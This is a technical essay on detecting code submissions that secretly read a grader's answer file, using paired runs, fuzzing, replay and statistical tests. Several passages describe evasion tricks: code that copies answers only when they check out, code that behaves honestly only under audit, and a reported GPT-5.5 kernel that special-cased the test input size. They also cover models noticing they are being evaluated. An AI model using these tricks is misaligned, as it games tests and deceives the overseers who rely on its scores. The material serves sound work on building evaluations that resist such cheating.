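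One run of the grader can count as several trials, since each test case has its own answer. Suppose there are five cases, none with a true answer that starts with 0, and the tester replaces the first number of each answer with a different one chosen at random from 0 to 99. Each case then has a 1 in 99 chance of exposing `branch`. One altered run catches it about 5% of the time, so the tester needs 60 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. If the tester instead uses the plausible false answer 0, 3, 4, one run is enough.

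A small p is less serious in grading than in security. It means the submission returns the same output with the true answers as with nearly any false ones, so the true answers gained it almost nothing on those inputs. When the file contains 3, 4, 8, `branch` would have returned 3, 4, 8 without it. If the expected output had been 0, 3, 4, the file would have turned a fail into a pass, but then almost any change to the first number would have exposed `branch`.

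Random sampling will almost never find a trigger on one exact value. For example, a submission might compute its own totals unless the first number in the answer file is 1,905,418,207, in which case it copies the file. A random 32-bit number has that value about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) draws. A million clean runs would correctly bound p at 3 in a million, but the real p is more than 10,000 times smaller. A 95% chance of detecting the trigger would take almost 13 billion runs, or about 400 years at one run per second. The trigger has no effect on today's grading if today's file doesn't start with that number, but a later version of the test set might.

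The bound also holds only for the kind of alteration the tester sampled. After 3,000 clean runs of `branch` with only the last numbers changed, a tester could correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of such changes affect its output, but would know nothing about changes to the first number.

### Generating better pairs

In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2015), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues measured how much the choice of test cases matters. They tested a simulated computer that labels every number as secret or public and should keep secrets from affecting public memory. They put six bugs into its rules, one at a time, and gave QuickCheck, a random testing tool, up to five minutes to find each one. Each test ran two short programs that differed only in their secret numbers.

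Two programs generated independently would almost never have the same public parts. Hriţcu and colleagues therefore generated one program at random and made the other by changing only its secrets, much as a tester makes an altered file from the true one. They tried five ways of generating the first program. The last column gives the average time each took to find a bug that labelled the sum of a secret number and a public number as public.

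| How they generated the program | Bugs found | Tests discarded | Time to find the addition bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random instructions | 4 of 6 | 79% | 83 s |
| More instructions that prevent early crashes | 4 of 6 | 62% | 5.3 s |
| Short sequences that make sense together | 6 of 6 | 65% | 0.56 s |
| The same, with more valid memory addresses | 6 of 6 | 59% | 0.03 s |
| Running the program while generating it, to avoid crashes | 6 of 6 | 4% | 0.0009 s |

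A test counted only if both programs finished properly, and uniformly random programs crashed after less than half a step on average. The simplest method ran 24,000 tests per second and the best ran only about 3,300, but far more of the best method's tests could reveal something.

One of the bugs that the simplest method missed was in the rule for loading a number from memory. At its average speed, the method would have made about 7 million attempts in five minutes. The best method found the same bug in 4 milliseconds on average, or roughly 13 tests. So how easily a bug is found can depend heavily on how the tests are sampled.

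Comparing more of each run's result also helped. On a more complex version of the machine, Hriţcu and colleagues missed one bug when they compared only the final memories, but found it in 52 seconds on average when they also compared the stack and the position in the program. The broader comparison reduced the time to find another bug from 69 seconds to 7.

An altered file that crashes the submission is like a discarded test, because the run ends before the altered answers can affect the result. This is another reason to keep each answer's type and length when altering it.

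### Searching with feedback

A tester can also use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Fuzzers, tools that test programs on large numbers of semi-random inputs, often do this by making small changes to earlier inputs and keeping the ones that reach new code. Researchers have adapted fuzzers to look for information leaks in conventional software, where nobody was trying to hide the leak. The success rates from that work may not apply to code from an agent that wants to conceal its use of the answers.

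*Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) describes LeakFuzzer, a tool built on the fuzzer AFL++ that varies the public input, the secret input or both. For each run, it stores short hashes of the public input, the secret and the output. If two runs with the same public input give different outputs, LeakFuzzer treats this as a possible leak and reruns it 100 times to rule out random variation. It also fills unused memory with a pattern derived from the secret, so that a program that reads leftover memory gives a different output when the secret changes.

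Storing the outputs saves many runs, because N secrets give N(N − 1)/2 pairs to compare but the program only has to run N times. For example, if a program's secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program reports only whether the secret is greater than 2, three of the six possible pairs reveal the leak. A tester who runs a fresh pair each time may need as many as eight runs, but one who keeps the outputs needs at most four. Comparing every altered run with the same first run gives this saving automatically.

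Blackwell and colleagues tested LeakFuzzer on ten C and C++ programs with known leaks, the largest with over 900,000 lines. Seven of the leaks were real vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. They ran 20 searches of 24 hours on each program. LeakFuzzer found every leak in at least some of the searches. It found the leaks in six programs in all 20 searches, but found the one in a 439-line network driver in only 8. Ordinary fuzzing with added error detectors found three of the ten leaks, and a model checker, which tries to prove or refute noninterference mathematically, found two.

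For the network driver, a single clean search would be weak evidence. At a detection rate of 40% per search, the formula above requires six searches for a 95% chance of finding the leak.

DifFuzz, by Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu (2018), in *DIFFUZZ*, looks for Java programs whose cost, such as running time, depends on a secret. It searches for one public input x and two secrets k and k′ that make

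δ = |c(x, k) − c(x, k′)|

as large as possible, where c is usually the number of instructions executed. It keeps a changed input if δ reaches a new record or the program reaches new code.

In one example, the program compares a 16-byte guess with a stored password and stops at the first mismatch. The random starting input gave no difference in instruction count between the two secrets. Within 69 seconds, DifFuzz had found the maximum difference, 47 instructions, using one secret that matched the guess completely and another that differed at the first byte. A random 16-byte secret would match with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, but the search could find the bytes one at a time because each additional matching byte made the program run slightly longer. It could not do this with a program that compares a whole 32-bit number in one step, because a partial match would not change the running time.

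DifFuzz also found large differences in three repaired programs that existing analysis tools had judged safe. In one, adding 10 to the largest possible integer produced a negative number, and the program skipped its loops. But Nilizadeh and colleagues point out that a difference of zero may only mean that the search was too short. On one set of small vulnerable programs, the average time to the first difference ranged from about 3 seconds to almost 8 minutes.

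Hypertests, sets of runs that together test a hyperproperty, can also help to locate a leak in the code. *HyperGI* (Mesecan, Blackwell and colleagues, 2021) splits the range of public inputs in half, tries several inputs from each half with different secrets, keeps the half that leaks more, and repeats. This found the leaks in three small C programs in under two hours each, while 320 hours of ordinary fuzzing found none. The method works best when the leaking inputs lie close together, since an isolated one can easily end up in the discarded half.

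HyperGI then deletes each line of the program in turn and measures how much the leak shrinks. The lines whose removal shrinks it most are the most likely source. A tester could do the same with a copy of a submission, but deleting single lines would not work for `branch`, because removing either its `if` line or the line below it makes the program invalid Python. Replacing the indented line with `pass`, which does nothing, keeps the program valid and makes the difference disappear.

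### Coverage for pairs of runs

Software testers often judge a set of tests by its branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that at least one test takes. Branch coverage is a poor guide to whether a program depends on the answers. `copy` has no branches, so one run gives full coverage without showing whether the output depends on the answers. `branch` has two, and a single run with the true answers can cover both, because the stored answer starts with 3 for the input 3, 1, 4 and with 0 for the input 0, 5, 2. That run still doesn't show what `branch` would return for either input with a different answer file.

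LeakFuzzer's results on the network driver show the same problem in real code. In 19 of the 20 searches, it covered 17 of the program's 28 branches, yet at least 11 of those searches missed the leak.

In the 2015 position paper *Hypertesting*, Kinder argued that line coverage means even less for hypertests than for ordinary tests. Measuring the share of possible runs covered doesn't work either, because the total number of runs is unknown or infinite. Kinder therefore called for new coverage criteria.

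Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella (2024), in *Hypertesting of Programs*, proposed one, which they call hypercoverage. It counts pairs of places in the code where a public output gets its value. Their example, slightly shortened here, has a secret `key` and a public `log`:

```python
if key == 0:   log = key + 5   # A
elif log == 0: log = 5         # B
elif key > 6:  log = key       # C
else:          log = 0         # D
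```

Four assignments make 10 unordered pairs, including each assignment paired with itself. A and B always produce 5, and D always produces 0, so AA, BB, DD and AB can't show a difference. B runs only if `log` starts at 0, while C and D run only if it doesn't, so two runs with the same public input can't produce BC or BD. That leaves AC, AD, CC and CD. For example, if `log` starts at 6, a key of 0 leads to A and gives 5, while a key of 1 leads to D and gives 0.

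Covering a pair is necessary for finding a leak through it, but not sufficient. For `branch`, the important pair is its two `return` lines, which two runs reach with the same input but different answer files. With the input 0, 0, 0, both lines return 0, 0, 0, so the tester covers the pair without seeing a difference in output.

Pasqua and colleagues tested two tools on 34 small Java programs, 14 of which leaked. HyperFuzz generates pairs at random, while HyperEvo uses hypercoverage to guide its search. With at most 2,000 calls per program, HyperFuzz found 12 of the leaks and HyperEvo found all 14. The two that HyperFuzz missed were in programs where it had covered only about two thirds of the pairs. This supports the criterion, but HyperEvo's advantage comes from only two small programs.

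HyperEvo also measures how close a condition came to having the opposite result. Such a measure could guide a search towards the trigger 1,905,418,207, since closer numbers would score better. It wouldn't help if the submission compared a cryptographic hash of the number instead, because the hashes of nearby numbers are unrelated.

Another kind of coverage measures differences between the internal states of the two runs. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, simulate two copies of a processor with different secrets. After every clock cycle they note which internal registers differ, and they favour tests that produce new patterns of differences. On one processor, giving extra weight to rare patterns roughly doubled the median coverage compared with a search that ignored coverage. On another, which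 was known to leak, higher coverage led to faster detection. *HyperFuzzing for SoC Security Validation* also uses coverage to guide tests of hyperproperties, for systems that combine many components on one chip.

Testers of submissions can likewise compare which lines ran and how many instructions each run executed. An internal difference is weak evidence by itself, because of programs like `discard`, but it shows which inputs to test with more altered runs.

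### Dividing a budget of 1,000 calls

Suppose the tester can afford to call the submission 1,000 times. Each input needs one call with the true answers and one for each altered file, so m inputs and n altered files cost m(n + 1) calls. Let q be the share of inputs that reach the code that uses the answer, and r the share of altered values that then change the output. If the tester draws both at random, the probability of detection is

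1 − [1 − q(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)]ᵐ.

The table compares a dependence in rarely used code (q = 1%, r = 50%) with one that needs a rare value (q = 50%, r = 1%).

| Inputs | Altered files | Detection, rarely used code | Detection, rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 250 | 3 | 89% | 98% |
| 100 | 9 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 | 99 | 10% | 98% |

When the tester doesn't know which problem to expect, using many inputs with a few altered answer files each is better than making 99 altered files for ten inputs. With only ten inputs, the submission may never reach the relevant code.

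In practice, the tester also needs a repeat run and should keep some calls for inputs that look suspicious. NIFuzz makes a similar division between exploring new inputs and exploiting promising ones. A reasonable plan would be:

| Purpose | Inputs | Files | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, true answers | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Repeat run | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Altered runs | 160 | 3 | 480 |
| Follow-up on suspicious inputs | 10 | 20 | 200 |

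One of the three altered files should contain the answers that a different reading of the task would give. Another can contain random plausible values, and the third can contain extreme values, such as zeros and very large numbers, to cross any thresholds. If the answers are yes/no labels, the tester can flip all of them in one file and a different random half in each of the others. Flipping half will probably catch a program that only checks whether two labels agree.

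For the follow-up, the tester picks the ten inputs for which the altered answers made the most difference inside the program without changing its output. One of the 20 files contains the true answers to those ten cases, because shortening the file may itself change the output. The other 19 are altered. In the rare-value example, the first three altered files would detect the dependence about 91% of the time if they were random draws. The follow-up would raise this to almost 99% if all ten inputs reach the relevant code.

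The follow-up is little help in testing rarely used code. If only 1% of inputs reach that code, there is a 20% chance that none of the 160 inputs will. The tester can improve the odds by reading the submission for conditions on its input, such as a check for long lists, and adding inputs that meet them. The tester doesn't need to work out the correct answers for these inputs. Two different made-up answers are enough, because the test compares outputs, not scores.

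## Telling a real difference from random variation

Many honest programs return different outputs in two runs even when nothing has changed. The variation can come from several sources:

| Source | Example in an honest submission | How the tester can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | A search that starts from a random point | Fix the seed |
| Clock | A search that stops after two seconds | Return recorded times |
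| Thread order | Results listed in the order that threads finish | Use one thread or a fixed order |
| Hash order | A printed Python set of words | Fix the hash seed |
| Network replies | A session number from a server | Return recorded replies |
| Machine state | A report of free memory | Return constants |
| GPU arithmetic | A sum whose last digit changes | Use fixed algorithms on the same GPU |

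GPU arithmetic varies because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two causes within machine-learning software, neither of which is controlled by fixing the random seed. One is atomic operations, which let threads add to a shared number in whatever order they arrive. The other is autotuning, in which the software picks an algorithm and may not pick the same one each time.

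Repeat runs on a single GPU usually agree, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different GPU models may use different algorithms for the same calculation. The tester should therefore use the same GPU for every run.

Suppose an honest submission returns one valid output in 90% of runs and another in the remaining 10%. If the tester compares one run with the true answers and one with altered answers, the outputs will differ 18% of the time. If the tester adds a second run with the true answers and counts only cases where the altered run differs from both, the false-alarm rate falls to 9%. The tester would need 22 runs with the true answers to get it below 1%.

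### Two definitions for programs that vary

The earlier definition of noninterference required a single output for each input. For a program with random behaviour, there are two natural replacements. One compares the sets of possible outputs:

{outputs that P(x, k) can give} = {outputs that P(x, k′) can give}.

The other compares how likely each output y is:

Pr[P(x, k) = y] = Pr[P(x, k′) = y] for every y.

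Each condition must hold for all x, k and k′. For programs like these, generalized noninterference amounts to the condition on sets. Equal probabilities imply equal sets, but equal sets don't imply equal probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. As a submission for a task with yes/no answers, it could look like this, where `label` looks up the answer in the answer file:

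```python
def guess(case):
    return random.choice([0, 1, label(case)])
```

| Stored label | Chance of returning 0 | Chance of returning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

`guess` can produce either output whatever the label is, so it satisfies the condition on sets. It violates the one on probabilities, and it gets two thirds of the cases right without any skill. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* gives a more extreme example, a system that almost always shows one user's secret to another but very occasionally, when a cosmic ray strikes, shows a random string instead. Every string remains possible for every secret, so the system satisfies a condition on sets.

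A program can also violate the condition on probabilities without copying the secret. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, describe two threads that write to the same variable, the first writing 1 and the second writing 0. Whichever finishes last determines the final value. The secret affects only how long the first thread takes. If a coin toss decides which thread runs at each step, the final value is 1 half the time for one secret and 13/16 of the time for the other.

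The condition on sets is also hard to test. If a thousand altered runs never return 3, 4, 8, the next one still might. Clarkson and Schneider prove that no finite set of runs can refute a requirement of this kind. The tool in *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) therefore analyses the code as well, looking for a run and a proof that no other run matches it in the required way.

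The condition on probabilities is better for grading because it rules out `guess`, and a tester can collect evidence that a program violates it by running the program many times. But samples can never show that two probabilities are exactly equal, so *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) requires them to be equal only within a small tolerance ε.

### Removing the variation

Often the tester can avoid statistics by controlling the randomness. Let r stand for everything random or external that the submission receives, such as the seed and the clock times. If r is the same in both runs, the original definition applies again:

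P(x, k, r) = P(x, k′, r) for all x, k, k′ and r.

With a fixed seed, `guess` makes the same choices in both runs. It chooses the stored label for about 167 of 500 cases, and flipping the labels changes exactly those outputs. A program that guesses at random without reading the labels returns the same 500 outputs both times.

Fixing the thread order can expose a leak in the same way. Smith and Volpano point out that a program can satisfy the condition on sets when any thread may run next but become insecure when the threads take turns. In the two-thread example, taking turns makes the slower thread always finish last, so the final value reveals the secret.

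Requiring identical outputs under a fixed seed is stricter than requiring equal output probabilities. Suppose a submission tosses a fair coin and returns the stored label for heads and its opposite for tails. It returns 0 and 1 equally often for either label, so it gains nothing from the file. With a fixed seed, flipping a label always flips the output. This difference shows that the program uses the file, but not that doing so improves its score.

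### Agrigento and the traffic of Android apps

In *Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis*, Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues (2017) used paired runs on software with a lot of random variation. They wanted to find Android apps that send private data, such as the phone's ID or location, over the network, even in disguised form. One advertising library hashed the phone's ID, combined the hash with a random key, encrypted the result and sent it together with the key, so searching the traffic for the ID would find nothing. Changing the ID changes the traffic, but the random key also makes the traffic differ between runs with the same ID.

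Their tool, Agrigento, first learns what an app's traffic looks like when the private data stay the same:

1. It runs the app for ten minutes with simulated taps, and records the times and random identifiers that the app receives. It also records any text that the app encrypts with Android's own functions.
2. It deletes the app's data and runs the app again with the same taps. This time it returns the recorded times. In every run, random numbers come from a fixed list and readings such as free memory are constant.
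3. In the recorded traffic, it replaces known times and identifiers with placeholders and encrypted text with the original.
4. It repeats the run until three in a row show nothing new. The researchers set a limit of 20 runs.

Agrigento then changes the private data and runs the app once more. It ignores values that a server sent to the app earlier in the run and flags every other difference from the normal traffic.

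Without these controls, 82.1% of 100 popular apps produced varying traffic, and extra runs didn't eliminate the variation. In a separate check of 200 apps with the controls on and the private data unchanged, 39 still varied for reasons Agrigento couldn't identify. Testing in that check stopped after three runs with nothing new. Stopping after one raised the number to 55, and waiting for five gave no improvement.

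Agrigento flagged 46 of the 100 most popular apps. Continella and colleagues checked the results by hand, confirmed leaks in 42 and judged the other four probable false alarms. The analysis took 98 minutes per app on average.

Agrigento flagged 278 of 750 apps, while ReCon, a tool that learns to recognise leaks by the structure of network requests, flagged 155. Part of the gap comes from differences in how the researchers had operated the apps. When both tools analysed the same traffic, ReCon flagged 229 apps, and Agrigento flagged all of those and 49 more. The researchers confirmed leaks in 32 of the 49, found none in 5, and couldn't determine whether the other 12 leaked.

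Agrigento treats any unexplained difference as a possible leak. This causes false alarms for apps that generate their own random identifiers or use their own encryption, but it makes missed leaks less likely. However, its rule of ignoring values from a server can still cause missed leaks, because it assumes that the server doesn't already have the private data. A service on a grading machine might have the answers, so a tester who ignored its replies could miss a submission that copies answers they contain.

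### Recording and replaying random results

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics with enough random noise that one person's record hardly affects the result. A tester can look for mistakes in software that does this by running it on two datasets that differ in one record. But the noise makes the outputs differ even if the software is correct. The outputs can still differ if the tester fixes the random seed, because the record is supposed to have a small effect.

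Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, avoid random differences between runs by reusing the noisy results. Their tool, Re:cord-play, runs the software on the first dataset and records the input and output of every call to a function that adds noise, along with the state of the random number generator afterwards. In the second run, it logs the new input to each of these functions but returns the old output and restores the recorded state. Everything else in the program should then be the same as before.

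Erb and Fitzsimons give an example in *Research post* in which a program counts three records, doubles the count and passes 6 to a function that adds noise. The function returns 6.8. In the second run there are four records, so the function receives 8, but the tool again returns 6.8. The program had declared that one record could change the input by at most 1, but the tool detects a change of 2, so the program adds too little noise. The later steps receive 6.8 both times, so if they differ between runs, they must be getting information about the data some other way.

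This method found 13 privacy violations in an audit of 12 open-source libraries. One library called a certain noise function only if at least one person's data contained more than one entry. A call to that function therefore revealed that someone had multiple entries, regardless of the noise it added.

A tester can record the random numbers, clock times and network replies from the first run and return them in the altered run. For a submission that calls a language model, this means returning the model's recorded replies. The tester must not replay reads of the answer file, because the submission would then receive the true answers again.

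The altered run may also make a request that has no recorded reply. When an app asks for the time more often than in the first run, Agrigento gives it the real time. Re:cord-play stops and reports a difference if the sequence of calls changes. Stopping is better for submissions, as long as the repeat run made the same requests as the first. Otherwise, the new request may be ordinary variation.

Replaying a run requires control over every source of randomness. Cebere and colleagues can't use their tool to audit software that draws random numbers from special hardware unless they can replace that source. Programs that run on many threads or machines are also difficult to audit, because the tool would have to keep their random number generators synchronised.

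### A permutation test with ten runs

If the tester can't remove the variation, they can compare a group of runs with the true answers to a group with altered ones. Suppose a submission has 100 test cases, and the tester counts how many outputs match the original answers in each run:

| Answer file | Matches in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91, 93, 90, 94, 92 | 92 |
| Altered | 85, 88, 84, 87, 86 | 86 |

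If the answer file has no effect, any of the ten results could just as easily have come from either group. There are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five. Because every result in the first group is higher than every result in the second, only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference of 6 or more. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the file has no effect, is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8%.

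With five runs of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With four of each it is 2/70, or 2.9%, and with three it is 2/20, or 10%. A tester who wants a false-alarm rate below 1% therefore needs at least five runs of each kind.

The tester should randomize the order of the original and altered runs. If all the altered runs come last, a server that slows down during the day could make the two groups differ even if the code doesn't depend on the answers. The tester should also decide what to measure before starting. Trying 20 independent measures, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

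For 500 cases with equal numbers of each label, `guess` would match about 333 original labels with the true file and about 167 with flipped labels. In ten runs, the two sets of counts would almost certainly not overlap. But a program that returns the stored label only 1% of the time and otherwise picks a label at random would average 252.5 and 247.5 matches, while single runs typically vary by about 11. The tester would need roughly 80 runs with each file for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level. With a fixed seed, one pair of runs would reveal the program's dependence on the file more than 99% of the time, because any change in the output would be enough. The tester should therefore remove as much random variation as possible before using statistical tests.

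### Testing with classifiers

A permutation test needs a measure that reflects the dependence, and the tester may not know what to measure. *DT-SIM* (Bates and Near, 2024) uses a classifier to find the pattern. It tests protocols for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs without learning more about each other's inputs than the result reveals.

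The result itself often reveals something about those inputs. If two people learn the sum of their numbers, each can work out the other's number. DT-SIM therefore measures whether the messages reveal more than the permitted information does:

1. It runs the protocol many times with random inputs.
2. It trains one decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, to predict the other party's secrets from everything that one party saw.
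3. It trains another decision tree to predict them from only that party's own input and result.
4. It compares the two trees' errors on new runs.
5. It repeats all this many times and calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the tree with more information does better.

If the p-value is low enough, DT-SIM reports "insecure". Otherwise it reports only "maybe secure".

Bates and Near generated 500 random protocols, excluding any that a very weak version of the test could catch. DT-SIM eventually flagged all 500, using up to 4,000 training runs in each of 100 repetitions. Random protocols are usually insecure, so this result gives little information about false alarms. In versions of real protocols with planted bugs, DT-SIM found most leaks that exposed a secret directly. It often missed leaks that required working backwards from an intermediate result, which decision trees do poorly.

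A tester could adapt this to submissions by running one on many random answer files and training two classifiers to predict the stored answers. The first would receive the task inputs and any permitted information, such as the number of tests. The second would also receive the submission's outputs and running times. If the second classifier did better on new runs, the submission would be leaking information about the answer file. This would take far more runs than a permutation test, so it suits fast programs when the tester doesn't know what kind of dependence to look for.

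### How many flags are correct

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of flagged submissions that don't depend on the answers can be much higher than 1%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions use the answer file, and the test detects 95% of those. It correctly flags 19. It also flags 1% of the other 980, which is about 10. So about a third of the flags are false.

| Cheats among 1,000 submissions | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
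|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

Agrigento's results show the same effect. When it changed all the private data at once, only 4 of its 46 flags were probably false, partly because leaks were so common. Continella and colleagues also changed one kind of data at a time. When they changed only the phone number, Agrigento flagged 16 of the 100 apps, although none was sending it. Most of these false alarms came from variation that the tool couldn't account for.

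Retesting flagged submissions with new runs helps if the false alarms are due to chance. In the example with 20 cheats, retesting the 29 flagged submissions would leave an expected 18 correct flags and 0.1 false ones. Bates and Near also recommend rerunning a test after a flag, but note that one larger test is a better use of a fixed amount of computing. With 1,000 submissions, however, a second test takes little extra computing because only 29 of them need it.

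A second test doesn't help if the false alarm has a lasting cause. A program like `discard` that crashes on the altered file will fail every time, while an honest submission that crashes whenever a server is busy may pass the second test.

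## Whether the program or the agent can recognise the altered run

An altered run might fail to expose copying if either the submission or the agent that wrote it recognises the altered file as false. The submission receives the altered file when it runs, but it can only apply checks that the agent built into it, unless it calls a language model. The agent can reason more freely, but it finishes writing the code before the tester makes the altered file, so it can only guess what the file will contain.

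### What can give an altered file away

Mismatched copies and odd metadata are the easiest signals to remove, since the tester can alter every copy of an answer consistently. Altered values are harder to disguise. In ProbabilityBench's credit task, the lookup program's fallback rule agrees with 84% of the true labels. Flipping every label would lower agreement to 16%, which a simple check could detect. Flipping only 25 of the 500 labels at random would lower it to about 80%, which is much harder to tell from ordinary error. A program that copies the labels would still change all 25 decisions. Twenty such runs, each flipping a different group of labels, would cover the whole file.

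Agents can also pick up signals from the setting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adds rigid formatting and well-known benchmarks that a model remembers from training. Most of these signals are irrelevant to an ordinary submission, but an agent may notice them before it writes any code.

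### Recognising a false answer does not supply the true one

Suppose a submission checks the answer file, copies the answers if they look correct, and uses its own method if they look wrong. Suppose also that this check never makes a mistake and that each case has only one correct answer.

The submission gets every case right when given the true file, but returns the results of its own method when given an altered one. The two runs therefore differ in exactly the cases where its own method is wrong. It passed those cases only by copying from the file, so the number of changed outputs equals the number of points it gained that way.

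In the credit task, if the lookup program could detect every alteration, altering the file would have the same effect as deleting it, and the program would change the same 81 decisions as it does when the file is deleted. It would show no difference between the runs only if its own method were right in every case, and then it would gain nothing from the file.

An imperfect check leaves more differences. If the program recognises a share s of the flipped labels, and does so equally often whether or not its own rule is right, the average number of changed decisions is

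500(1 − s) + 81s = 500 − 419s.

| Share of flipped labels recognised | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 500 |
| 10% | 458 |
| 30% | 374 |
| 50% | about 290 |
| 100% | 81 |

A submission that stops with an error when it finds a false answer also exposes itself, because the tester records crashes.

The argument fails if the submission can get the true answers from somewhere else during the altered run, such as a copy the tester missed or its own source code. The argument also assumes the tester can detect small differences. If a submission's own method is right in 499 cases out of 500, only one output changes, and random variation could easily hide it.

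### Answers that are quicker to check than to find

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a task asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A program that tries every number from 2 upwards needs 82 divisions to find the answer, 83 × 97, but it can check a stored answer with one multiplication.

A submission could therefore multiply the stored numbers, return them if the product is right, and search for the factors otherwise. This check would detect any false answer, however plausible. The submission would return 83 and 97 in both runs, so its output would satisfy noninterference even though it copied the answer in the first run.

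The submission saves time by using the file, so the tester has to compare running times or instruction counts as well as outputs. With the true file, the submission needs one multiplication. With a false one, it also needs the whole search. If the number is so large that the search exceeds the time limit, the altered run times out, which is itself a difference. The submission could hide the gap by waiting in the run with the true file until the search would have finished, but it would then lose the time it saved by copying.

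When a task accepts more than one answer, the tester can also replace the stored answer with another correct one. For example, if the factors 83 and 97 are accepted in either order, the altered file can list 97 first. The product is still right, so the submission copies the new order, whereas a program that searches for factors from 2 upwards returns 83 and 97 in both runs.

### Code that behaves well only during an audit

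The argument above assumes that one of the compared runs is the run that produced the score. Suppose instead that the grader scores a submission on Monday, and on Tuesday an auditor runs it twice on another machine, once with the true answers and once with altered ones. If the submission can detect which day's conditions it is running under, it can copy the answers on Monday and use its own method in both of Tuesday's runs. The two audit runs then agree, and the auditor misses the copying. Any detectable difference between scoring and auditing is enough for this, so the submission doesn't need to recognise a false answer.

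The simplest remedy is to save the outputs of the scored run and compare the altered run with those. A submission that copied answers when it was scored would then have to reproduce them without the true answer file to avoid detection. The scored run can also be compared with the audit's own run on the true answers. A deterministic submission should give the same output in both, so a mismatch shows that it responds to something in its environment.

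A safer design makes the altered runs part of grading. The grader starts runs with true and altered files in random order, under otherwise identical conditions, and takes the score from a run with the true answers. Only the file itself can then indicate which run counts, and recognising a false file doesn't reveal the true answers.

This reduces the difference between audited and unaudited behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. If a program recognised the grader and worked more carefully when graded than in ordinary use, all the runs would still agree.

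### A kernel that recognised its test inputs

In *KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 wrote a program that took a special path under test conditions. They gave seven models the 250 problems in KernelBench. One problem was to write a fast version of ReLU, which changes only negative numbers. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right output was always identical to the input.

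GPT-5.5's code first checked whether the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which skipped the computation and produced a measured speedup of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark. For any other size, the code ran a real ReLU kernel. The prompt included the function that generates the test inputs, so their size and range were available to GPT-5.5.

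This program detected the task inputs and did not read the reference result, so changing that result would not have changed its output. Testing it on inputs of other sizes would also have missed the problem, because the program runs the correct kernel on those. Zhang and colleagues caught it by keeping the size and reversing the sign of every number. The correct output was then all zeros, but the program still returned its input.

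They consider the correct kernel for other sizes a sign that the cheating was deliberate. This is weak evidence by itself, because fast GPU code often has a special path for one size and a general path for the rest. The shortcut is harder to defend because it gives a wrong result for any input of the test size that contains a negative number.

The benchmark's hidden tests multiply the original inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Not all of these kernels cheated. One calculated a variance with a formula that is accurate enough for numbers between 0 and 1 but loses precision when they are three times larger.

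Zhang and colleagues then had two language models review the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. The researchers checked the six that both models flagged and classed four as hacks. At least one of these four is debatable. The kernel multiplies the numbers in a row one by one and stops when the running product reaches zero, which is wrong only if an infinity or an invalid number comes later in the row.

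To remove the remaining hacks, the researchers had the models write the kernels again without seeing the test inputs or their configuration. An agent that doesn't know the test conditions can't write code to recognise them. But hiding the configuration can also make legitimate kernels slower, because the models can't optimise for it. GPT-5.5 wrote another kernel specifically for data with 64 channels, which helped the kernel run 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

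Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent could anticipate their four fixed transformations. Altered answer files have the same weakness if the tester always makes the same change, so it is better to vary the change and hide the details from the agent.

### Agents that expect a test

An agent that suspects a check might leave the answers alone or paste them into its code. In either case, the altered run still correctly shows whether that submission depends on the answer file at run time. But the result may not hold for work the agent writes when it expects no check.

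*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated cybersecurity tasks at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models did so much more often.

OpenAI has compared safety tests with real use of its coding agent, Codex. The tests measured whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task. According to Infobae, references to being evaluated appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real cases.

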